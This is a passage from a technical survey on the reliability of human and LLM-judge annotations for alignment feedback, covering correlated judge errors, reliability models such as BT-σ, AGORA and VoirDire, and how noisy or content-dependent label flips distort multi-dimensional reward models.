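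Disagreements about harmlessness require the full procedure. Suppose that, of the 20 disputed responses, six recommend doses of medicine, nine joke about religion and five explain how to open locks. A pharmacist checks the doses and finds all six dangerous, so the seven annotators who labeled them safe were wrong, and their estimated accuracy on medical harm should fall. Judging the jokes requires evidence about a community, so the project records that 30 percent of the annotators found them harmful. With only ten annotators, the 95 percent interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent, so the project needs a larger and more representative sample before it relies on that figure. The company's policy determines whether explaining how to open locks counts as safe. If the policy allows this, the three annotators who labeled those five responses harmful should get clearer instructions, and their labels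 should be changed to "safe".

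## When the annotators are language models

A language model used as an annotator, or LLM judge, can label every item on every dimension for a fraction of the cost of human labeling. In Sunkavalli's study of essay grading, 12 models each scored 977 essays three times on five criteria. This much data makes even small differences in reliability detectable. An accuracy of 75 percent measured on 1,000 gold items, for example, has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

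Conditional independence is less plausible for LLM judges than for human annotators. LLM judges learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a latent-class model that assumes independence will overestimate their accuracy because they agree.

### Correlated errors

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the usual formula for correlated ratings, nine such judges provide as much evidence as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

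All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected total of less than one if their mistakes had been independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8 percent, while Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94 percent. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11 percent of gaps like this, even with access to the correct answers. However, some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

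More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared groups of judges on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark of response pairs, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset:

| Judges | RewardBench 2: accuracy | RewardBench 2: error correlation | PKU-SafeRLHF: accuracy | PKU-SafeRLHF: error correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
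| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, but on either dataset they together provide only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their accuracy advantage over small open models also shrinks from 26 points on RewardBench 2 to 6 on PKU-SafeRLHF. If errors were independent, a judge from this group should get 3.7 times the weight of a small open model on the first dataset but only 1.4 times on the second. An interaction between judge and dimension would produce this pattern, although the datasets also differ in many other ways. The large models may also apply a different standard of safety from the human annotators, in which case some of their shared errors are systematic disagreement.

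Asking one model repeatedly doesn't help much. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same judge. A majority vote over five answers from a small Qwen model was right 48.2 percent of the time, compared with 46.3 percent for a single answer. Mixing strong and weak models makes errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six large ones, the effective number of judges on RewardBench 2 rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5 against 93.3 percent).

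### BT-σ: one reliability per judge or several

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, tested whether LLM judges need a separate reliability for each dimension. They asked each judge which of two texts was better on one aspect, such as fluency, and recorded its probability of answering "A" rather than "B". Because judges often favor the text in one position, the researchers asked with the texts in both orders and averaged the results.

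Their model, BT-σ, adds one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)/\sigma_k}}$$

All judges share the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, while $\sigma_k$ describes how weakly judge $k$ responds to a difference between them. If A scores one point above B, a judge with a $\sigma_k$ of 0.5 should prefer A with probability 0.88, and a judge with a $\sigma_k$ of 2 with probability 0.62. Fitting the model means finding the scores and the $\sigma_k$ that maximize the likelihood:

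$$\mathcal{L} = \prod_k \prod_{(A,B)} P_k(A \succ B)^{\,p_k}\,\bigl(1-P_k(A \succ B)\bigr)^{1-p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that judge $k$ gave for that pair. If every $\sigma_k$ is the same, the result is equivalent to averaging the judges' probabilities and fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The fit uses no human labels. If a judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, no set of scores can reproduce its choices. The model therefore assigns a large $\sigma_k$ to an inconsistent judge $k$, which reduces that judge's influence on the scores. The aspect-specific version, BT-σ-asp, estimates a separate $\sigma_{kd}$ for each judge $k$ and aspect $d$.

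Qian and colleagues used eight open models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. The judges compared every pair among 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles (the SummEval dataset) and among six replies in each of 60 conversations (Topical-Chat). The table gives the rank correlation between the inferred ranking and human ratings, multiplied by 100:

| Dataset and aspect | Equal reliability | BT-σ | BT-σ-asp |
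|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SummEval: coherence | 53.94 | 57.38 | 57.36 |
| SummEval: consistency with the source | 47.86 | 47.47 | 47.56 |
| SummEval: fluency | 42.69 | 42.99 | 43.08 |
| SummEval: relevance | 53.11 | 54.15 | 54.56 |
| Topical-Chat: coherence | 60.05 | 59.02 | 58.94 |
| Topical-Chat: continuity | 53.87 | 56.30 | 54.92 |
| Topical-Chat: engagingness | 61.87 | 63.49 | 65.58 |
| Topical-Chat: naturalness | 58.20 | 60.56 | 60.71 |

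Using separate parameters for each aspect raised the result on engagingness by 2.1 points and lowered it on continuity by 1.4. No other aspect changed by more than about 0.4 points, and the average gain was 0.1 points on SummEval and 0.2 on Topical-Chat. Qian and colleagues conclude that one parameter per judge is often enough and that a judge's reliability is largely stable across aspects.

For these judges and aspects, that seems right. When the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each judge alone, the judges' ranks on coherence and consistency correlated at 0.88, and the same three models ranked lowest on both. The gaps between the better judges changed, though. Gemma-2-9B led by 13 points on coherence but was slightly behind two other models on consistency.

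However, the result is weak evidence about alignment feedback. Most of the aspects are qualities of writing or conversation, only consistency concerns faithfulness, and none concerns harm. On consistency, neither version of BT-σ did better than assuming that all judges are equally reliable. The SummEval prompt also named each aspect without defining it, so a judge could have taken "consistent" to mean that a summary doesn't contradict itself.

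Another problem is that $\sigma_k$ tracks a judge's self-consistency more closely than its accuracy. Across the judges, $1/\sigma_k$ correlated at 0.90 or more with how rarely a judge's preferences formed cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), but only at about 0.7 with how well its ranking matched human ratings. The correlation with human ratings was 0.54 when the aspect judged was consistency with the source. A judge that always prefers the longer summary never contradicts itself, so it could look reliable on every aspect. Fitting a separate $\sigma_k$ for each aspect therefore can't reveal a change in accuracy that leaves self-consistency the same.

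Research on safety judgments gives some reason to expect more variation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports lower agreement on safety and cultural sensitivity than on more clear-cut criteria, and notes that a judge may stand out for how much it agrees with other judges on some criteria but not others. These results concern agreement rather than accuracy, so they support testing whether harmlessness needs separate reliability parameters more than assuming that it does.

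### Faithfulness and correctness in legal answers

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, collected 2,400 answers to questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. The models had to answer from retrieved passages, some of which lacked the necessary information. Four LLM judges labeled the answers, with a separate request for each dimension:

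| Dimension | Possible labels | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whether the model answered | 3 | 99.9% | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| Faithfulness to the passages | 4 | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
| Correctness | 2 | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |
| Completeness | 2 | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.722 |

The chance correction for faithfulness and correctness is:

$$\kappa_{\text{faithful}} = \frac{84.3-74.7}{100-74.7} = 0.379 \qquad \kappa_{\text{correct}} = \frac{94.2-74.7}{100-74.7} = 0.771$$

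Franzone and colleagues attribute the low kappa for faithfulness to skew, since 86 percent of the labels were "fully supported". Skew does lower kappa, but chance agreement is the same for faithfulness and correctness, so skew can't explain why their kappas differ. They differ because the judges disagreed about faithfulness in 15.7 percent of comparisons and about correctness in only 5.8 percent. This may be partly because faithfulness had four possible labels and correctness only two. The judges could also check correctness against a reference answer, but had to search through ten passages to judge faithfulness.

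This is consistent with the BT-σ result, because faithfulness may be harder for all four judges without changing which of them is best. But it shows how an overall figure can hide disagreement on one dimension. Franzone and colleagues used one judge's labels to build 1,220 preference pairs, then rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' labels. The preference stayed the same in 91.7 percent of pairs and reversed in only 1.2 percent.

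Most of those pairs are easy, however. In 957 of them, the preference depends on whether the model answered or declined, and 99.8 percent of these preferences stayed the same. By subtraction, the preference changed in about 99 of the other 263 pairs, or 38 percent. Only 15 preferences reversed in total, so most of the 99 presumably became ties.

### Severity and halo in essay grading

LLM judges also differ in severity, or strictness. Sunkavalli found that all 12 judges' scores for Portuguese essays correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On English essays, the standard deviation of severity among judges was 8 to 15 times that implied by two trained human raters.

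Severity matters most for absolute scores and for yes-or-no labels such as "harmful". With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge wrongly failed 56 percent of the Portuguese essays. Subtracting its average bias, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced wrongful failures to 10 percent but raised wrongful passes from 1 to 16 percent. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge made them more consistent, but still less accurate than a second trained person's. Scores shifted by up to 133 points between versions of a model, so a severity estimate applies only to the version that produced the scores.

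The evidence is less clear on whether LLM judges show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they show at least as much as trained people, but it compared judges' scores on Portuguese essays with people's scores on English ones. When the judges and two people rated the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the person who showed more of it. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Requesting a score for each dimension separately is still a sensible precaution, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does so by default to avoid halo.

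### Small evaluation sets

LLM judges are cheap, but a specialized task may still have only 50 or 100 items for them to rate. On a scale from 1 to 5, a Dawid–Skene model has 25 cells in each judge's confusion matrix, and many of those would contain hardly any data. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, uses five parameters per judge instead:

$$P(\text{judge } j \text{ gives item } i \text{ a score of at least } k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_j\theta_i-\beta_{jk})}}$$

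Here $\theta_i$ is the item's quality, the $\beta_{jk}$ are thresholds that capture the judge's strictness, and $\alpha_j$ measures how sharply the judge's scores rise with quality. If $\alpha_j$ is close to zero, the scores contain almost no information about quality and barely affect the model's estimate of $\theta_i$. A prior pulls $\alpha_j$ towards zero for weak judges but leaves it large when the data support it.

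On random sets of 50 SummEval summaries, AGORA's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.550, compared with 0.529 for Dawid–Skene and 0.526 for a plain average. With all 1,600 summaries, AGORA and Dawid–Skene were almost equal, at 0.556 and 0.555. AGORA helps most when judges differ widely in quality. Dropping the highest and lowest scores and averaging the rest gave 0.545 on the small sets, so a project could get most of the benefit without modeling annotator reliability.

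Ahn fits AGORA separately to each dimension, so a judge can have a high $\alpha_j$ on fluency and a low one on faithfulness. The published results don't compare this with a shared $\alpha_j$, and Ahn leaves joint modeling of the dimensions to future work. With only 50 items per dimension, partial pooling is an obvious thing to try. AGORA also assumes that judges' errors are independent once the item's quality is known. Ahn tested it with added judges that scored at random, but these are much easier to detect than judges that all reward length, because random scores don't agree with the other judges' scores.

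### Biases that the judges share

*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves for a simple model that judges' agreement alone can't separate quality from a shared bias. Suppose judges' scores depend on a response's quality and its length, which vary independently and on the same scale. Swapping the two influences would produce exactly the same distribution of scores. Scoring more responses wouldn't help, because nothing in the scores identifies which influence is quality.

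VoirDire gets the missing information from an experiment. It rewrites some responses to change a feature that shouldn't matter, such as their length or formatting, and has the same judges score both versions. If $\Delta_m$ lists the judges' score changes for rewrite $m$, the method averages over all $M$ rewrites:

$$G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \Delta_m\Delta_m^{\top}$$

The diagonal of this table shows how strongly each judge reacts to the rewrites, and the other entries show which judges react together. VoirDire can first shrink the part of the scores that reacts most. It then chooses the judges' weights $w$ to maximize:

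$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(w^{\top}\tilde{x})}{w^{\top}Gw+\rho\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

The numerator measures how much the weighted score, computed from the adjusted scores $\tilde{x}$, varies between responses. The first term of the denominator measures how much the weighted score moves when only the irrelevant feature changes, and the second term limits how much the weights depend on a noisy estimate of $G$.

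VoirDire beat the existing methods on 11 of 12 datasets, using judges with at most 14 billion parameters. On RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 60.5 to 65.8 percent. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, the average error fell only from 0.98 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 4. The exception was CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity, where VoirDire was right 73.9 percent of the time and the best existing method 74.7 percent. This exception matters for alignment work because CivilComments is the dataset most closely related to harmlessness.

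Different features are irrelevant for different dimensions. Removing a safety warning could make a response more harmful without making it less faithful to its source. Shortening a summary could make it more faithful by removing its only invented fact. A project would have to choose and check rewrites separately for each dimension, and it would need human labels to do so. Shin and Sala used 10 to 15 percent of each dataset to select rewrites and settings, which for CivilComments is up to 750 labeled comments.

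### When human gold items are still needed

No method that uses only the judges' labels can tell a biased majority from a correct one, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. The gold items should therefore include some on which every judge agrees. In Kohli's main experiment, 9 percent of unanimous verdicts were wrong, and a project that sent only disputed items to people would have missed all of these errors. Checking 200 unanimous items would estimate an error rate of that size to within about 4 percentage points.

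Each dimension needs its own gold items, because accuracy on one dataset can be a poor predictor of accuracy on another: it was 92 percent on RewardBench 2 but 71 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF. Experts should label these items where possible, because LLM judges can agree with crowdworkers rather than experts.

Human review need not be equal on every dimension. Cong and colleagues found smaller mismatches between people and LLM judges on fluency and relevance than on consistency and coherence. They suggest prioritizing human review for summaries that are likely to be easy for people to judge but hard for LLMs.

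Correcting a judge's severity takes fewer labels. In Sunkavalli's test, 30 essays with human scores removed the average bias almost as well as 100. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions of a judge was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, and that check needs no new human labels.

Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that limits how many human labels an LLM judge can save when measuring a model's performance. If the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction for its bias can cut the required labels by more than half. A team that would need 400 human-labeled items without a judge would still need at least 200 with such a judge.

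## What pooled labels do to a reward model

Labeling mistakes affect users through the reward model, and the damage depends on how a project pools its labels. Some projects train a reward model for each dimension and add the scores, while others train a single model on overall preferences. With either approach, annotators' mistakes can change how much each dimension counts without anyone intending it.

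### Adding up separate reward models

Suppose a careful annotator would prefer response A to response B on some dimension with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$. Here $\Delta$ is the true gap between their scores, and $\sigma(\Delta)=1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ is the Bradley–Terry curve. The flip rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the dataset contains the opposite of the careful annotator's label. An annotator who tosses a coin on a fifth of the pairs has a flip rate of 10 percent, because half the tosses come out right. The labels then favor A with probability:

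$$\tilde P = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr) = \varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

With enough data, a reward model reproduces this probability, so the gap it learns is $\tilde\Delta=\log\bigl(\tilde P/(1-\tilde P)\bigr)$. When the true gap is small, $\sigma(\Delta)$ is about $\tfrac12+\Delta/4$. Substituting this gives $\tilde P\approx\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta/4$, so $\tilde\Delta\approx(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$. If 10 percent of helpfulness labels and 30 percent of faithfulness labels are flipped, the learned gaps are about 0.8 and 0.4 times the true ones. An equally weighted sum of the two learned rewards then counts helpfulness about twice as heavily as faithfulness.

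Large gaps shrink even more:

| True gap | Learned gap, 10% flips | Learned gap, 30% flips |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 0.85 |

Suppose the crisp summary of the encyclopedia entry is 1 unit more helpful than the clumsy one and 1.5 units less faithful, so its total score should be 0.5 lower. The helpfulness labels favor it with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.731 = 0.685, which gives a learned gap of +0.78. The faithfulness labels favor it with probability 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.182 = 0.373, which gives a gap of −0.52. The crisp summary therefore scores 0.26 higher in total, and training will push the language model towards summaries like it.

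The last row of the table, with 30 percent flips, is more worrying because no faithfulness error can lower a response's score by more than 0.85. A response that is more than 1.1 units more helpful than the other therefore wins however unfaithful it is. This limit is exact only for a pair considered in isolation. When a model has to score several responses consistently, the small gaps between neighbors can add up to more than 0.85.

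Majority voting doesn't fix the imbalance. If three annotators label each pair independently, a majority vote multiplies small gaps on both dimensions by about 1.5, so helpfulness still counts twice as much. In the example, the learned gaps become +1.18 and −0.78, and the wrong summary wins by a larger margin.

The result also holds when mistakes are more common on some pairs than on others. Sun and colleagues describe annotators whose accuracy rises with the gap. They choose the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\beta$ is their ability. The learned gap is then $\beta\Delta$, which has no upper limit. Abilities of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.4 on faithfulness would give learned gaps of +0.8 and −0.6, so the crisp summary would still score higher.

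This problem arises whenever fixed weights combine scores learned from labels of different quality. It doesn't arise if a team uses each score separately, for example by rejecting every response whose faithfulness score is below a threshold set using checked examples.

### What random flips leave intact

On a single dimension, random flips do much less harm. If the flip rate is below 50 percent and unrelated to content, $\tilde P$ is above one half exactly when $\sigma(\Delta)$ is, so the better response still gets the higher score. Sun and colleagues point out that choosing the best response requires only the right order, not the right distances. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that optimizing any reward that keeps the true order improves on the starting model. They prove separately that noisy labels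 don't change the best reward model under symmetric losses, which don't include the usual logistic loss.

The distances between scores affect how far training moves the language model from its starting point. RLHF usually penalizes that drift, and halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

Noisy labels also contain less information. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning directly from comparisons, shows that randomly flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels multiplies the average training update by $1-2\varepsilon$ without making individual labels less variable. Measuring a small gap with the same precision therefore takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, which is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10 percent and 6.3 times at 30 percent.

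Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly flipped preference labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses halved at a flip rate of 16 percent in a reward model with 86 million parameters, and at 33 percent in one with 2 billion. The formula predicts that small gaps halve at 25 percent and large ones at a lower rate. The smaller model's result fits that prediction, but the larger model needed more flips than the formula predicts.

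Flipping 10 percent of the labels lowered the share of test pairs the model ranked correctly by only 0.9 percentage points. A project could therefore test its helpfulness and faithfulness models, find both accurate enough, and not notice that their scores have shrunk by different amounts.

Wu's results also suggest that a reward model's scores depend more on response length when its training labels are noisier. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped, which left the labels with no information. A faithfulness model trained on very noisy labels may therefore partly reward length, and adding its score to a helpfulness score would then count length as faithfulness.

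### One overall preference

When annotators give a single overall preference, a noisy dimension doesn't automatically lose weight. Suppose an annotator perceives the helpfulness gap as $\Delta_h+e_h$ and the faithfulness gap as $\Delta_f+e_f$, where the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero. The annotator adds the two and picks A if the total is positive. The probability of picking A is:

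$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta_h+\Delta_f}{\sqrt{s_h^2+s_f^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $s_h$ and $s_f$ are the standard deviations of the errors. Noise in judging faithfulness increases the denominator, which divides both gaps, so the effects of both dimensions shrink by the same factor. If both standard deviations are 0.5, annotators pick the crisp summary 24 percent of the time. If $s_f$ rises to 1.5, they pick it 38 percent of the time, so the labels are less decisive but the crisp summary still loses most comparisons.

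Overlooking errors has a different effect. An annotator who doesn't notice an invented fact perceives no faithfulness gap at all, and so judges the pair on helpfulness alone. If this happens with probability $m$:

$$P(A\succ B)=(1-m)\,\sigma(\Delta_h+\Delta_f)+m\,\sigma(\Delta_h)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac14\bigl(\Delta_h+(1-m)\Delta_f\bigr)$$

The weight of faithfulness falls to about $1-m$, where $m$ is the share of errors annotators overlook, while helpfulness keeps its full weight. When $m$ is 0.6, annotators pick the crisp summary 59 percent of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.36 higher. The crisp summary starts to win once annotators overlook just over a third of the errors.

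More labels can average out the perception noise in the first case, but not the overlooked errors in the second, which always push in the same direction. Factuality seems closer to the second case. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers caught at most about one in five factual errors in ordinary responses. That would leave factuality with a fifth of its proper weight or less, which fits its small effect on overall scores.

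The calculation assumes that annotators overlook large and small errors equally often. An invented death in a summary is presumably easier to catch than a date that is off by a year, so serious errors should lose less weight than minor ones, unless the serious errors take expert knowledge to spot.

### Errors that depend on the content

Mistakes can also concentrate on particular topics. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) notes that human annotators may lack expertise in some of the math and coding problems they judge. The reward model learns nothing about those problems if the annotators only guess, and it learns to prefer the worse answers if they are usually wrong.

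Suppose a project sends its questions about drug doses to annotators with no medical training, and 60 percent of the time they choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is then −0.2, so the learned gap has the wrong sign. Collecting more labels from the same annotators makes the majority wrong more often, from 60 percent of the time with one label per pair to 75 percent with 11 and 98 percent with 101.

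The problem is hard to see in average reliability. If dose questions make up 5 percent of the data and the flip rate elsewhere is 10 percent, the overall flip rate is 12.5 percent, which looks like the harmless case described above.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, simulated flips that depend on content. They used a rule based on features of the responses to decide which labels to reverse, then trained a language model with one billion parameters by DPO and tested it on clean pairs from Anthropic's HH_Golden dataset:

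| Labels reversed | Accuracy on clean pairs | Win rate against the starting model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

With 40 percent of the training labels reversed, the model got 41 percent of the clean test pairs wrong, so it seems to have learned the reversals. Reversing 10 percent of labels lowered accuracy by 5.4 points here, compared with 0.9 points for Wu's random flips. The comparison is rough because the datasets and models differ, but the direction agrees with the derivation.

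Real flips are unlikely to be as systematic as these. The rule reversed every label it scored above a threshold, while annotators who struggle with long responses would still label some of them correctly. But real flips probably still depend on content to some extent. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement. *CleanRM* (2026) shows theoretically that ordinary training pushes a reward model to memorize wrong labels on the items where they are most common.

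Wu also tried flips that depend on how close the two responses are. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Annotators do make more mistakes on close pairs, but when they can't tell two responses apart, they get about half of such pairs wrong, not all of them. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* proves that if flips depend only on the size of the gap and stay below 50 percent, the average update for each pair still favors the better response.

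### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who gave a label or which question they were answering. They worked out what a Bradley–Terry model learns in its presence. If annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, labels are unlimited, and the model can give each response any score, it ranks the responses by their Borda count:

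$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{b}P(a\succ b)$$

This is the probability that response $a$ beats a given response, averaged over all $N$ responses. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate earns points for every rival ranked below them.

Suppose half the labels concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness. Each response's Borda count is then the average of its percentiles on the two dimensions. A response at the 95th percentile for helpfulness and the 10th for harmlessness gets 0.525, so it ranks above one at the 50th percentile on both. Percentiles don't record how much worse one response is than another, so the response at the 10th percentile for harmlessness might be a tasteless joke or a recipe for nerve gas, depending on the other responses in the data.

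Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. If 80 percent of users lose 1 unit from seeing the information and 20 percent gain 10, including it helps by 1.2 units on average. But responses that include it lose four comparisons in five, so the reward model learns to score them lower.

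Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone, even an unlimited number of them, are not always enough to rank responses by average benefit. The comparisons show that the low-income students preferred the information, but not how much they needed it. Comparisons are enough if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, and that distribution meets a mild condition.

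They then trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness labels, its harmlessness labels, and a mixture of the two. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Training labels | Scores the harmful answer higher | Picks the more helpful response |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
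| Both, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixed model scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. Any kind of averaging might produce this result, so it is better evidence that mixing the dimensions makes a reward model worse than that the model follows the Borda count exactly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the response accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness labels and 77 percent when it was trained on harmlessness labels, but only 53 percent when it was trained on a mixture of the two. A project can use a drop like this to detect that its labels combine different questions, even if nobody recorded what those questions were.

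Mixing comparisons from different dimensions does more harm when their labels are unequally reliable. Suppose half the comparisons of the two summaries concern helpfulness and half concern faithfulness. Without label flips, the crisp summary wins 0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.182 = 46 percent of the comparisons and loses overall. With flip rates of 10 percent for helpfulness and 30 percent for faithfulness, it wins 0.5 × 0.685 + 0.5 × 0.373 = 53 percent. A single reward model trained on the mixture therefore ranks the crisp summary higher, the same mistake that summing two separate reward models produces.

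Label flips are harmless when they occur at a uniform rate $\varepsilon$, because every response's Borda count changes from $\mathrm{BC}$ to $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\mathrm{BC}$, which preserves the order. Under the theorem's conditions, this result applies to the usual logistic loss.

A flip rate that varies with content can change how a reward model ranks answers even if the rate never reaches 50 percent. Suppose three answers have true scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the best one is so technical that annotators flip 45 percent of the comparisons that involve it but none of the comparisons between the other two. The best answer beats the second 52 percent of the time and the worst 55 percent of the time, an average of 53 percent. The second-best answer wins 48 percent against the best and 88 percent against the worst, an average of 68 percent, so the reward model ranks it first.

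### Contested pairs

*Diverging Preferences* examines how reward models treat pairs that annotators disagreed on. The researchers released the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had at most a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs were contested, compared with 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

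The researchers drew up a list of ten causes from 100 contested pairs in each dataset, then classified 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have more than one cause:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
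| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences, not annotators' mistakes. That is convincing for poems and formatting, but they inferred the causes by reading the pairs. If a long response contains a subtle error, an annotator who missed it can look the same as one who simply likes detail. More of the disagreements could therefore involve competence than the last row suggests.

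Next, they trained reward models on either the majority label for each pair or every individual label. The table gives the average probability that a model assigned to the response it preferred in held-out pairs:

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
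| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Contested | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

The models were about as confident on contested pairs as on those where annotators agreed. On MultiPref, they were most confident on pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

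This is understandable with majority labels, because a three-to-one split and a unanimous vote look identical in the training data. Individual labels lowered the model's confidence by similar amounts on agreed and contested pairs, even though evenly split labels pull the model towards 0.5. The model apparently learned that annotators often disagree, but not which new pairs they would disagree about.

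A small score gap therefore does not indicate that a pair is contested. Given one contested pair and one agreed pair, a rule that picks the pair with the smaller gap would identify the contested one only 44 to 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The researchers did better with a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed this kind of model, but the researchers trained it differently. It identified the contested pair 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 58 percent on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences as accurately as the ordinary models.

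LLM judges showed the same pattern. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 74 percent of contested pairs and 73 percent of agreed ones. When annotators disagreed over whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the compliant response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. A project that replaced its divided annotators with this judge would adopt a more permissive harmlessness policy, perhaps without noticing.

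### Experiments that vary noise by dimension

Researchers could test the derivations directly by flipping 10 percent of the helpfulness labels and 30 percent of the faithfulness labels in a clean dataset, training reward models on the result, and counting how often an unfaithful response gets the higher score when it should lose. I know of no such experiment on text published in 2025 or 2026.

In the closest work, *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions*, Wang, Xie and Nakayama (2026) studied a reward model that scores AI-generated videos on five dimensions, including visual quality and factual consistency. They calculated how strongly each training label influenced the model, a common way to find suspicious labels. The 0.5 percent of videos with the most suspicious labels differed greatly between dimensions. Together the five sets covered 2.14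 percent of the data, close to the 2.5 percent they would cover with no overlap. This supports checking labels separately for each dimension, although a label can also have a strong influence because it is correct but hard to learn.

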